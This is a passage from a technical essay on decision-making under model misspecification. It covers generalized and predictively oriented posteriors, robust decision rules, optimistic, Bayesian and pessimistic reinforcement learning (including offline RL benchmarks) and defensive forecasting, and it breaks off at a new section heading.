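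A learner can notice this. If the model and prior were correct, the probability that the mixture's total log loss is at least K nats lower than that of a model drawn from the prior would be at most e^(−K). After about 90 data points in one run, the mixture was ahead of the best model by more than 30 nats, which would have a probability below one in ten trillion under those assumptions. A Bayesian who made this check would know that something was wrong with the models, but Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to do next.

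### Repairs that keep a single distribution

One repair is to learn more slowly. A generalized posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior, so η acts like the learning rate in Hedge. Grünwald's SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order, averages the individual models' log losses under the current posterior, and adds up these averages. It then uses the η with the smallest total. Scoring the averaged forecast instead, as a Bayesian would, rewards good mixtures of bad models and leads to values of η near 1.

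In a version of the regression problem with polynomials, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 after 100 data points and performed well. In the main experiments it needed about twice as much data as with correct models, as expected when half the data points are uninformative. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that slower learning helps because, below some critical value of η, the generalized posterior is identical to the ordinary posterior for a different class of models, which contains the truth. Convergence is slower by a constant factor.

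Grünwald's 2012 convergence theorem for SafeBayes assumes independent data, enough prior weight near the best model, and a limit on how much the models' probabilities can differ. Normal distributions violate the last condition, so the theorem does not cover the regression experiments. The theorem also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. According to the paper's supplement, SafeBayes cannot handle some problems with false models. A forecaster who cares only about log loss should stay with ordinary Bayes, because its mixture does better on that measure.

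Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson's coarsened posterior, published in 2019, conditions on the event that the model produced data close to what was observed, whereas an ordinary posterior conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data. If the allowed difference, measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a generalized posterior with η = α/(α + n) after n observations. The data therefore never count for more than α observations in total, which limits how confident the learner can become. The user has to state in advance roughly how wrong the models are.

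Neither repair helps the learner that keeps buying tickets on tails, because both leave 0.4 as the favorite. In 2016 Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed replacing log loss in the update with whatever loss matters to the user. The posterior weight of each option is then its prior weight times e^(−η·total loss), which is again Hedge's formula. They derived this formula by requiring the learner to reach the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in parts.

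Suppose the learner scores each hypothesis by the money its bets would have lost, with η = 1. After 200 flips, half of them heads, bets based on 0.4 would have lost 10 and bets based on 0.7 would have gained 10. The odds are now e^20, or about 485 million to 1, in favor of 0.7, so the learner sells the tickets and makes money. The odds show how much to trust 0.7 for choosing these bets, though it is still the worse description of the coin. If the other side switches to tickets on heads at a price of 0.6, a learner that follows 0.7 will buy them and lose an average of 0.1 on each. The learner therefore has to know the loss in advance. It also needs a value for η, which measuring the loss in dollars does not determine.

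### Posteriors aimed at prediction

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, object that all these methods usually end up putting nearly all their probability on a single parameter value, even when no value fits. They argue that a scientist whose model cannot explain the data should stay uncertain, however much more data of the same kind comes in.

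The ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over models that minimizes the average log loss of the individual models under Q, plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. As data accumulate, the penalty becomes negligible and the posterior concentrates on the best single model. A predictively oriented (PrO) posterior instead minimizes the log loss of the models' averaged forecast, plus the same kind of penalty. If a mixture predicts better than any single model, the weights settle on that mixture. In the coin example, the weights approach 2/3 on the 0.4 model and 1/3 on the 0.7 model, so the forecast approaches 1/2.

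The table compares the methods on this coin when half the flips are heads. The learning rate is 0.4, and α is 50, which allows for an average divergence of 0.02 nats.

| Method | Odds for 0.4 after 200 flips | Odds for 0.4 in the long run | Long-run forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 630,000 to 1 | No limit | 0.40 |
| Learning rate of 0.4 | 209 to 1 | No limit | 0.40 |
| Coarsened posterior | 14 to 1 | 28 to 1 | 0.41 |
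| PrO posterior with log loss | 1.9 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.50 |

The weights of a PrO posterior reflect roughly what share of the data each model describes best. In one regression example, a coefficient is +2 or −2 at random for each data point, but the model assumes one fixed value. An ordinary posterior would settle near 0, which is wrong for every point. A PrO posterior can put half its weight near each value and recover the true distribution. McLatchie and colleagues point out that robust methods designed for Huber's contamination do not help with this kind of error.

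They prove that if no single model is best, PrO posteriors eventually predict strictly better than generalized posteriors that use the same measure of accuracy. If one of the models is true, the two perform almost equally well. The theorem assumes a convex measure of accuracy and several regularity conditions. The forecast probabilities are guaranteed to be correct in the long run only if some mixture of the models equals the truth.

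PrO posteriors also violate the requirement behind loss-based updating, since there is no simple way to get the new posterior from the old one and the latest observation, which is a drawback for a learner with little memory. PrO posteriors generally have no explicit formula either, so statisticians must approximate them by simulation. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, derive an approximation whose density a computer can evaluate at any point, and test it on problems from spatial statistics, physics and epidemiology.

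SafeBayes lowers the learning rate to stop the learner from relying on good mixtures of bad models, while a PrO posterior looks for such mixtures. The choice between them depends on the purpose, because estimating the regression line requires models that are good individually, but any mixture that predicts well can give a probability for the next outcome. Defenders of single distributions therefore have a workable answer to misspecification if they know what the distribution is for. The convergence results for both methods assume independent observations from one source, so they do not cover an opponent who adapts to the learner.

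### Surrounding each model with a penalized set

Economists have taken the opposite course. Instead of looking for a better single distribution, they keep the models and make decisions that allow for the models being wrong. Hansen and Sargent (2020), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, distinguish a decision maker's structured models, which have a theory behind them, from unstructured alternatives that are statistically close to them. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a rule for such a decision maker from axioms about preference. In the version that uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, the value of an action is the smallest value, over all distributions p, of

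expected payoff under p + λ × (divergence of p from the nearest structured model).

The rule takes every distribution into account but adds a penalty that grows with the distribution's distance from the structured models. If λ is very large, only the structured models matter and the rule reduces to maximin over them. A smaller λ makes the decision maker more cautious. The paper also extends the analysis to a broader family of criteria, including a Bayesian version.

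Suppose the learner has ruled out 0.7 and kept only 0.4, and it can again buy a ticket on tails for 0.55. Under 0.4 it expects to gain 0.05. For a single model, the rule's value is −λ·ln E[e^(−payoff/λ)], where the expectation is taken under the model. With λ = 1, the value of buying is −0.07, reached at a distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.64, so the learner declines. With λ = 5, the value is +0.03, so it buys. The learner avoids this losing bet for any λ below about 2.45. It also declines to sell, so it misses the gain that someone who knew the coin was fair would make.

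A learner can use the penalized set to make cautious decisions without believing in any of the alternatives it contains. But the rule offers no protection against events that all the structured models rule out, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives such an event positive probability. Huber's contamination neighborhoods do include distributions that allow such events.

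The rule also requires a choice of λ. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) lets the agent's concern depend on experience. The agent has a prior over its models but fears that the true one is missing, and it worries less if some model has explained past observations well. In the long run it may maximize expected utility, apply a fixed penalty or follow the maximin rule, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence raises its concern.

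The coin example shows why the speed matters. The hypothesis 0.4 falls short of a fair coin by about 4 nats after 200 flips and 204 nats after 10,000, but the shortfall per flip stays near 0.020 nats. The agent's concern will therefore grow without limit if it follows the total shortfall, but level off if it follows the average.

Lanzani also finds that such agents can go through cycles, and applies the model to monetary policy. An agent may take a cautious action, find that its models explain the results, become bolder, and then get results that the models explain badly. Making the agent's concern that its models are wrong depend on how well they fit past results is sensible if the environment is indifferent to the agent. But an opponent who knew the rule could behave as the models predict until the agent stopped worrying, and then exploit it.

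## Sets of environment models in reinforcement learning, 2002 to 2026

Lanzani's agents become more cautious when their models fit past observations poorly. Reinforcement learning researchers have also long used sets of models, but they disagree about whether a set calls for caution. Some have the learner plan with the most favorable model in the set, and others with the least favorable. Bayesian learners instead keep a single distribution over models and either sample from it or average over it.

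The usual model of an environment in this field is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. When the learner takes action a in state s, it receives a random reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). The probabilities of both depend only on s and a. A learner that knows the MDP can find the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, by value iteration. This method repeatedly sets each state's value to the highest expected sum of immediate reward and next state's value that any action gives.

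### Planning with the most favorable model

In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published E³, and Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published R-Max. Both algorithms provably learn to act nearly optimally in an unknown MDP within a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states S and actions A. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Jaksch, Ortner and Auer obtained much better bounds with UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps an explicit confidence set of MDPs.

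The set contains every MDP that is close enough to what the learner has observed. If the learner has taken action a in state s N times by step t, the set allows any distribution over next states whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

√(14·S·ln(2At/δ)/N).

A similar limit applies to the mean reward. If the environment is an MDP with these states, the set contains it at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

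Suppose there are three states and two actions, δ is 0.05, and the learner has spread 100,000 steps evenly over all six state-action pairs. The limit is then 0.20. Suppose also that the three possible next states after some action have values 10, 6 and 0, and that the learner has seen them with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an expected value of 6.8. UCRL2 moves 0.1 of the probability, the most the limit allows, from the worst state to the best, and so plans with an expected value of 7.8. A pessimistic learner with the same set would move 0.1 from the best state to the worst and plan with 5.8.

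UCRL2 does this for every state and action during value iteration, which yields the most favorable MDP in the set and its best policy. The learner follows this policy until its visits to some state-action pair have doubled, then recomputes the set and the policy. Optimism works here because the learner gains either way. If the policy earns as much as the favorable MDP predicts, it is at least as good as the true optimum, since the set contains the true MDP. If it earns less, the learner collects data where its estimates were too high, which shrinks the set there.

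Jaksch and colleagues' regret bound compares the learner with a policy that has the highest possible long-run average reward. It depends on the diameter D of the MDP, the average number of steps that the quickest route takes between the two states that are furthest apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34·D·S·√(A·T·ln(T/δ)).

Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below 0.015·√(DSAT). The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in T but are far apart. With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is uninformative until about 12 billion steps have passed, when the lower bound is only about 74,000.

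A finite diameter also means that the learner can always get back to a good state after any mistake. In an environment with irreversible mistakes, an optimistic learner may try a fatal action because it knows little about that action.

UCRL2 can handle an environment that changes a limited number of times if the learner restarts the algorithm on a schedule, though regret then grows like T^(2/3). Jaksch and colleagues report a 2009 result that an opponent who chooses rewards in response to the learner's history can make regret grow faster, in proportion to T.

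### Sampling one model from a posterior

A Bayesian learner can explore without a confidence set. In posterior sampling, which Malcolm Strens proposed for reinforcement learning in 2000, the learner has a prior over MDPs and updates it by Bayes' rule. At the start of each H-step episode, it draws one MDP from the posterior and follows that MDP's best policy until the episode ends. If the learner knows little about an action, the action will look good in some draws, so the learner tries it from time to time. Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013) proved finite-time regret bounds for this method in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. One advantage they list is that the analysis is separate from the algorithm, so a loose bound in the proof does not make the learner behave worse. In an optimistic algorithm, the same loose bound enlarges the confidence set and so changes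 what the learner does.

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, attribute UCRL2's worse performance to the shape of its confidence set. UCRL2 sets a separate limit for each state and action, so its set is like a rectangular box. The most favorable MDP is at a corner of the box, where every estimate is too high at once, which almost never happens when errors are independent.

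They illustrate this with an MDP in which each episode leads from a starting state to one of many equally likely states, each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1. If there are 100 such states and the learner has seen 1,000 episodes, it has visited each state about 10 times. Ignoring constants, its uncertainty is 1/√10, or 0.32, for each state's reward but only 1/√1,000, or 0.03, for the average reward, because the errors mostly cancel. An optimistic learner that raises every reward estimate by 0.32 therefore also raises its estimate of the average by 0.32, about ten times as much as it needs to.

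A rounder set of models would fit the errors better, but planning with it can be intractable. In linear bandits, where an arm's mean reward is a linear function of known features, optimizing over an ellipsoid of plausible parameters can be NP-hard. Posterior sampling avoids this problem because it solves only one ordinary MDP at a time.

If the true MDP is drawn from the prior, then it and the sampled MDP have the same distribution given the data. Osband and Van Roy use this fact to show that the expected regret of posterior sampling is at most about twice the bound for any optimistic algorithm of UCRL2's type. For a standard class of priors, they also prove a bound of order H·√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was H·S·√(AT), which is ten times higher with 100 states.

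In Osband and Van Roy's experiments, the learner starts at one end of a chain of N states and earns a positive expected reward only by moving right at every step. A learner that explores inefficiently needs on the order of 2^N episodes to discover this. They tried chains of 2 to 100 states, with ten runs for each chain and up to ten million episodes per run. Posterior sampling found the best policy in every run and learned orders of magnitude faster than UCRL2, even on fairly small chains.

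These bounds on expected regret are weaker than UCRL2's because they average over the prior, whereas UCRL2's bound holds for each MDP. The chains offer some reassurance, since Osband and Van Roy chose them to be as hard as possible and they are not at all typical of the prior, although the prior still included them. Among learners that can explore and recover, a single posterior has performed well compared with optimistic sets, and it often takes less computation. We can learn little about caution from this comparison, because optimistic sets were never meant to provide it.

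### Planning with the least favorable model

Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the theory of robust MDPs in 2005. The learner chooses a policy, nature chooses the transition probabilities from a set, and the learner wants the highest reward it can guarantee. This is the maximin rule for a whole sequence of decisions. If P(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions over next states, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, the guaranteed value V of each state satisfies

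V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·V(s′) ].

The inner minimum is the lower expectation of the next state's value. Finding it takes little extra work for sets like UCRL2's, as in the example where it was 5.8.

The equation requires the model's probabilities to be chosen separately for each state and action, so the set of models has to be rectangular. Suppose the learner passes through two states. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability q and the second gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − q, where q is the same unknown number between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected total is 1 whatever q is. A worst-case method that works backward one state at a time will use q = 0.8 in the second state and q = 0.2 in the first, so it will guarantee only 0.4. A best-case method would make the opposite error and expect 1.6.

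To get the right answer, the learner must track how nature's choices in different states constrain one another. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that finding that answer is NP-hard for general sets, even when the learner is only evaluating a given policy. Credal networks are hard to compute with for much the same reason. Designers of robust MDPs therefore usually use rectangular sets and accept the excessive caution that results.

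### Two logged arms

The choice between optimism and pessimism is clearest in offline learning, where the learner must choose a policy using only a fixed log of past experience. Suppose the log covers two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. Arm A gave 1 in 600 of its 1,000 pulls, a mean of 0.60, and arm B gave 1 in both of its pulls, a mean of 1.0.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, analyze rules that use a confidence interval for each arm. With k arms, the interval for an arm pulled n times extends √(2·ln(k/δ)/n) on either side of its observed mean. With δ = 0.05, that distance is 0.086 for A and 1.92 for B. The table cuts the intervals off at 0 and 1. It also shows two Bayesian learners that maximize the expected success rate. One has a uniform prior over each arm's rate, and the other has a Beta prior equivalent to 20 earlier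 pulls, half of them successes.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest observed mean | 0.600 | 1.000 | B |
| Optimism (upper limit) | 0.686 | 1.000 | B |
| Pessimism (lower limit) | 0.514 | 0.000 | A |
| Bayes, uniform prior | 0.600 | 0.750 | B |
| Bayes, prior worth 20 pulls | 0.598 | 0.545 | A |

A single prior can reproduce the cautious choice. The Bayesian switches from B to A once the prior counts as much as slightly more than 8 pulls. Someone who knows that most arms of this kind succeed about half the time has a good reason to use such a prior, and can explain choosing A without mentioning worst cases. Without that knowledge, the Bayesian still has to choose the prior's strength somehow, and the decision depends on it. The pessimist's choice is less sensitive here, because the interval uses 2.7 times 1/√n and any multiple above 0.6 leads to A.

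For a learner that cannot explore, Xiao and colleagues proved that picking the arm with the highest mean, the highest upper limit or the highest lower limit gives nearly the same worst-case regret against the best arm. The worst case therefore does not show that pessimism, the last of these rules, is the right one. Up to logarithmic factors, all three match the best possible guarantee, which depends on the arm with the fewest pulls. Two pulls of B give so little information that every rule does badly in some environment.

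No rule does as well as possible in every environment. Pessimism does well if the log contains many pulls of at least one good arm, and optimism does well if it contains many pulls of every bad arm. The first condition is usually easier to meet. If there are ten arms and the log covers a random five thoroughly and the others only once, pessimism has a lower regret bound than optimism with probability at least 99.6 percent. With two arms, one of them well covered, that probability falls to 50 percent. Xiao and colleagues introduce a different criterion to justify pessimism in general, which compares a rule's regret in each environment with how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value there.

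### Pessimistic offline learning

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain what goes wrong without pessimism. Suppose a log contains 1,000 pulls of one arm with a mean reward of 1, and one pull of each of 100 arms with a mean reward of 0, all with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The highest observed reward among the 100 arms will be about 2.5, so a learner that chooses the arm with the highest observed mean will almost certainly choose one of them. If it first subtracts 3/√n from each observed mean, where n is the number of times that arm was pulled, the good arm scores about 0.9, and one of the others beats it in only about one in 200 such logs.

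Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, extends this to MDPs. It works backward from the last step and subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) from the estimated value of each action. If every Γ is at least as large as the error in the corresponding estimate, the learner's policy falls short of the optimal one by at most twice the sum of the penalties that the optimal policy would incur. The log therefore has to cover only the states and actions that the optimal policy uses, whereas earlier theory usually required it to cover every state and action.

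*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures this coverage by C\*, the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy takes an action in a state and how often the log contains it. C\* is 1 if an expert produced the log. For a bandit with N logged pulls, the pessimistic learner's regret against the best arm is of order √(C\*/N), ignoring logarithms. If the log of arms A and B reflects how often its author chose each one, C\* is 1.002 if A is the better arm and 501 if B is. The corresponding bounds are 0.03 and 0.71, so pessimism has a useful guarantee only if the arm with more data is the better one.

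Pessimism is not always the best way to use such logs. Rashidinejad and colleagues found that if the best arm accounts for more than half the pulls, choosing the most common arm makes regret fall exponentially with N, much faster than under the pessimistic rule. But a learner would have to know that the best arm accounts for most of the pulls. When the right action depends on the context, the pessimistic rule achieves the best possible rate for every value of C\*, even if the learner doesn't know C\*.

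*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) applies the maximin rule to whole models. The learner keeps the models that fit the logged data well and chooses the policy whose worst-case value across them is highest. It can compete with any policy that the data covers, provided that the true model is in the model class.

Practical systems approximate these ideas with neural networks. MOPO, from 2020, trains several models on the log and subtracts a penalty from the reward where their predictions are too uncertain. MOReL, from the same year, treats regions the log covers poorly as a dead end with a very low reward. The standard test was D4RL, a collection of logs that includes simulated robots learning to run and hop. Its scores are scaled so that 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. MOPO averaged 70.3 on 12 of the datasets.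 By 2025, the best pessimistic method in one large comparison, VIPO, averaged 83.6.

### Policies that keep learning

The Bayesian reply is that a policy can adapt to what the learner observes as it acts. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner in a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture shows which one, but the learner has seen too few pictures to read it reliably. Suppose it gives the doors probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A policy that always does the same thing in the same situation tries the most likely door forever and escapes 40 percent of the time. A policy that remembers which doors it has tried can go through them from most to least likely, so it always escapes, after two attempts on average.

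A log generally leaves many MDPs possible, and the learner learns more about which one it is in as it acts. The policy with the highest expected reward under the posterior therefore depends on everything the learner has seen since it started. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best fixed policy, however pessimistic, can do far worse than this adaptive one. They approximate the adaptive policy with an ensemble of value functions. The learner trains in advance to act under every weighting of the ensemble's members, then reduces the weight of each member whose predictions fail.

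After training on logs from 1,000 mazes, this method solved 79 percent of new mazes, compared with 75 percent for a pessimistic version. With only 200 training mazes, the figures were 31 and 23 percent. On D4RL the gains were small, and on one dataset the method did slightly worse than the pessimistic version. The paper suggests that the D4RL logs rarely leave several clearly different possibilities open.

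*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) dropped the penalty for uncertainty. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of 100 models as a rough posterior. It then trains a policy with memory to maximize the average reward over simulated episodes, each using one model from the ensemble.

Without a penalty, such learners tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the log. Most earlier methods simulated only a few steps and then added an estimate of all later rewards, and much of the overestimation comes from that estimate. NEUBAY keeps simulating, often for 64 to 512 steps, until the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. With a discount of 1 percent per step, the final estimate keeps 95 percent of its value after 5 steps but less than 1 percent after 500. Stopping the simulations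 earlier made the scores collapse on many datasets.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The last two rows compare NEUBAY only with other methods that learn a model of the environment. NEUBAY set a new record on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant. Its results fit the theory fairly well. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behavior, where there is most to gain from trying something new. It was also among the best on 5 of the 7 datasets with mediocre behavior and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with mediocre behavior and narrow coverage.

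Ni and colleagues also tested NEUBAY with a penalty added and everything else unchanged. On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty made almost no difference on average, and a heavy one lowered the average score from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets, however, and on one of the hopping datasets a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. As is common for these benchmarks, they chose two settings for each dataset according to how well the finished policy did in the real environment. A learner that has only a log cannot do that, so all of these methods may do worse in practice.

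I read these results as showing that offline learning does not require pessimism, and that whether pessimism is the better choice depends on the logged data and how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier example with arms A and B, a learner with 1,000 more pulls could first try B 20 times. If B's true rate is 0.3, this loses 6 successes on average. If B's true rate is 0.9, always pulling B would produce about 300 more successes than always pulling A. Even the Bayesian learner whose prior favors A gives B a 31 percent chance of being better, so it should try B. This argument does not apply if each arm is a medical treatment and the learner will choose only once.

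Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers should aim for adaptable policies whenever learning continues after deployment. If offline training gives an action almost no probability, later training may never discover that it is good. They add that an adaptive policy can still avoid risks, and that adaptation becomes more important if the environment has changed since the offline data was collected. In that case, however, the posterior is useful only if the prior allowed for the change.

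### When the truth is outside the set

Nearly all of these guarantees assume some form of realizability. UCRL2's set contains the true environment with high probability only if the environment is an MDP with the states that the learner distinguishes. Posterior sampling assumes that the environment is drawn from the prior. Jin and colleagues describe their assumption as minimal, but it still requires the logged data to come from the MDP that the learner is modeling. The sets therefore protect against having too little data. They shrink as data accumulate, and if the model class excludes the true environment, they shrink around a wrong model.

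The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat shows how badly this can go. Let the reward in each round be 1 minus the loss. Suppose the learner has a log of a million rounds of random play and models the game as a two-armed bandit, where reward depends only on the current move. Half of the logged defections followed a cooperative move and earned 1, and the other half earned 0.2, so defection averages 0.6. Half of the cooperative moves earned 0.8 and the other half earned 0, so cooperation averages 0.4.

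With half a million pulls per arm, Xiao and colleagues' intervals extend only 0.004 on either side of these averages, so the optimist, the pessimist and the Bayesian all choose to defect. The pessimist calculates that defecting will earn at least 0.596 per round, but it earns 0.2, while always cooperating would have earned 0.8. An adaptive Bayesian with the same model would eventually detect the error, but its average for defecting would take about 500,000 rounds of defection to fall to 0.4.

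A designer can allow for such errors by adding a misspecification term to the penalty, because the proof for pessimistic value iteration only requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error. If the model may misjudge each action's value by up to b at every step, even with unlimited data, adding b to every penalty restores the guarantee. Over H steps, this increases the possible shortfall from the optimal policy by 2Hb, and more data will not reduce that increase. The enlarged set is like Huber's contamination neighborhoods, which also stay the same size however much data arrive.

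Model errors also weaken the guarantees for optimistic learners. In 2019 Chi Jin, Zhuoran Yang and others studied MDPs that are only approximately linear in known features. If the linear model can be wrong by up to ζ, the regret bound for their optimistic algorithm over T steps gains a term proportional to ζT, which eventually outgrows the usual √T term. Even small errors can matter over long episodes. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end without rewards, and the model omits this chance, a policy predicted to earn 100 over 100 steps will earn about 63 on average.

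In the Prisoner's Dilemma, b would have to be at least 0.4 to cover the errors for both moves. The pessimist's guarantee for defecting then falls to just under 0.2, which is correct. But the same term lowers the score for cooperating by the same amount, so the learner still defects. Such a misspecification term corrects the learner's guarantee but doesn't improve its choices unless the designer knows which estimates are likely to be wrong. Robust bandits address a related problem by being optimistic about which credal set is true and pessimistic within it.

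A richer model class would solve the problem here. If the state includes the learner's previous move, the game is an MDP with two states, and UCRL2 will learn to cooperate. But an opponent who reacts to the last 20 moves requires about a million states, and UCRL2's regret bound is then uninformative for about the first 5 × 10¹⁹ steps.

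## Single-valued forecasts that no betting strategy can exploit, 1985 to 2026

Some forecasters choose each probability so that someone betting against their forecasts cannot keep making money, whatever an opponent does, so they don't need to model how the opponent reacts. They give each event a single probability and do not assume that any hypothesis is true, which challenges the idea that a limited learner needs sets of models.

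### Calibration and the rule that defeats it

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated in the long run. Dawid thought this result was destructive to the Bayesian theory of coherence. A forecaster can easily turn out to be badly calibrated, but a Bayesian gives that outcome probability zero in advance.

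*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no prior can guarantee calibration. The philosopher Gordon Belot gives a simple version of the argument, which he credits to Oakes and Dawid. Suppose the event happens on every day with a forecast below 1/2 and on no other day. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and the average forecast in it differs from the event's frequency by at least 1/2.

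Against this rule, Laplace's rule of succession gives the forecasts 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. The event happens half the time, but never after a forecast of 1/2 and always after a slightly lower one. Dawid's theorem implies that a Bayesian forecaster making these forecasts must have given this sequence of events probability zero. Yet generating the sequence takes only slightly more computation than forecasting it, since it only requires running the forecaster's program and then choosing the opposite outcome.

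Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated by randomizing, as in matching pennies, provided that nature settles the outcome before seeing which forecast was drawn. Suppose the forecaster says 0.49 or 0.51 with equal chances. Nature then cannot make the event happen more often on the 0.49 days. If the event happens on half of all days, it happens on about half the days in each group, so both forecasts are off by only about 0.01. If it happens more often, the forecaster moves to higher numbers.

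For each value that the forecaster uses, the error is the gap between the expected and actual number of events on the days when it uses that value. The total error is the sum of these gaps. Foster and Vohra's method keeps this total to the order of T^(2/3) after T days. Yuval Dagan and colleagues published the first improvement on that exponent in 2025.

### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, avoided randomizing by restricting the bettor instead. In each round, a skeptic first announces a stake S(p), the number of tickets on the event that the skeptic will buy if the forecast is p. A ticket costs p and pays 1 if the event happens. A negative stake means selling tickets. The forecaster sees the whole function S and announces p. Reality then decides whether the event happens, and it may be as hostile as it likes. If y is 1 when the event happens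 and 0 when it does not, the skeptic gains

S(p)·(y − p).

The function S must be continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast can change the stake only slightly.

Suppose the stake is 0.6 − p. If the forecast is 0.3, the skeptic buys 0.3 tickets and gains 0.21 if the event happens or loses 0.09 if it does not. If the forecast is 0.8, the skeptic sells 0.2 tickets and loses 0.04 if the event happens or gains 0.16 if it does not. The forecaster therefore says 0.6, which makes the stake zero, so the skeptic gains nothing whatever happens.

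If the stake S varies continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can always keep the skeptic from profiting. If S is positive for some forecasts and negative for others, it is zero at some forecast in between, and the forecaster chooses that one. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster says 1, so the skeptic pays the full value for each ticket and cannot profit. If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster says 0, and the skeptic sells tickets for nothing. The skeptic's capital therefore never grows, on any sequence of events. *Predictions as statements and decisions* (2006) credits Akimichi Takemura with the first version of this result, in 2004, and extends it well beyond yes-or-no events.

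The quality of the forecasts depends on the skeptic's betting strategy. Against a skeptic who always stakes 0.6 − p, the forecaster forecasts 0.6 every day, even if the event never happens. To get calibrated forecasts, the designer needs a skeptic who would grow rich if the forecasts were not calibrated.

Vovk and colleagues build this skeptic from many small accounts. One account might bet a fraction ε of its capital on the event whenever the forecast is close to 0.3, reducing the bet smoothly to zero for forecasts further away. It grows rich if the event happens on clearly more than 30 percent of those days. A second account bets the other way, and other pairs watch other values. Suppose there are 100 accounts with equal starting capital. The total never grows and no account can go below zero, so no account ever has more than 100 times what it started with. After N forecasts close to 0.3,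 the frequency of the event can therefore exceed the average forecast by at most about

(ln 100)/(εN) + ε.

With ε = 0.02 and N = 10,000, this is 0.043. The second account gives the same limit in the other direction.

If outcomes follow the rule that defeats Laplace, the defensive forecasts approach 1/2. The event still happens exactly when the forecast is slightly below 1/2, so the forecaster fails the strict test. But only someone who can see the forecasts with unlimited precision could detect this failure.

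*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) showed that the randomized method follows from the continuous one. Suppose a skeptic buys one ticket if the forecast is below 1/2 and sells one otherwise. This stake jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, and against a deterministic forecaster the skeptic can gain at least 0.5 in every round. If the forecaster instead draws 0.49 or 0.51 with equal chances, the average stake is zero and the skeptic gains only 0.01 per round on average. Randomizing the forecast has the same effect as smoothing the stake. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster never has to randomize between more than two values.

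Calibration alone is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who says 1/2 every day is calibrated on a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. Vovk and colleagues therefore let the accounts' bets also depend on whatever else the forecaster knows that day, such as the previous outcome, much as Fudenberg and Levine sorted rounds into categories.

They also tested a simplified algorithm. It looks for a forecast p that makes a weighted sum of the past errors zero, with more weight on errors from days when the forecast was close to p. Halving the range of possible forecasts ten times is enough to find one. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. The next 1,000 bits were all 0, and its forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule would still give about 1/4 after all of them. When 1,000 ones followed, the forecasts rose again but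 paused for a while around 1/2.

### Prices for mathematical sentences

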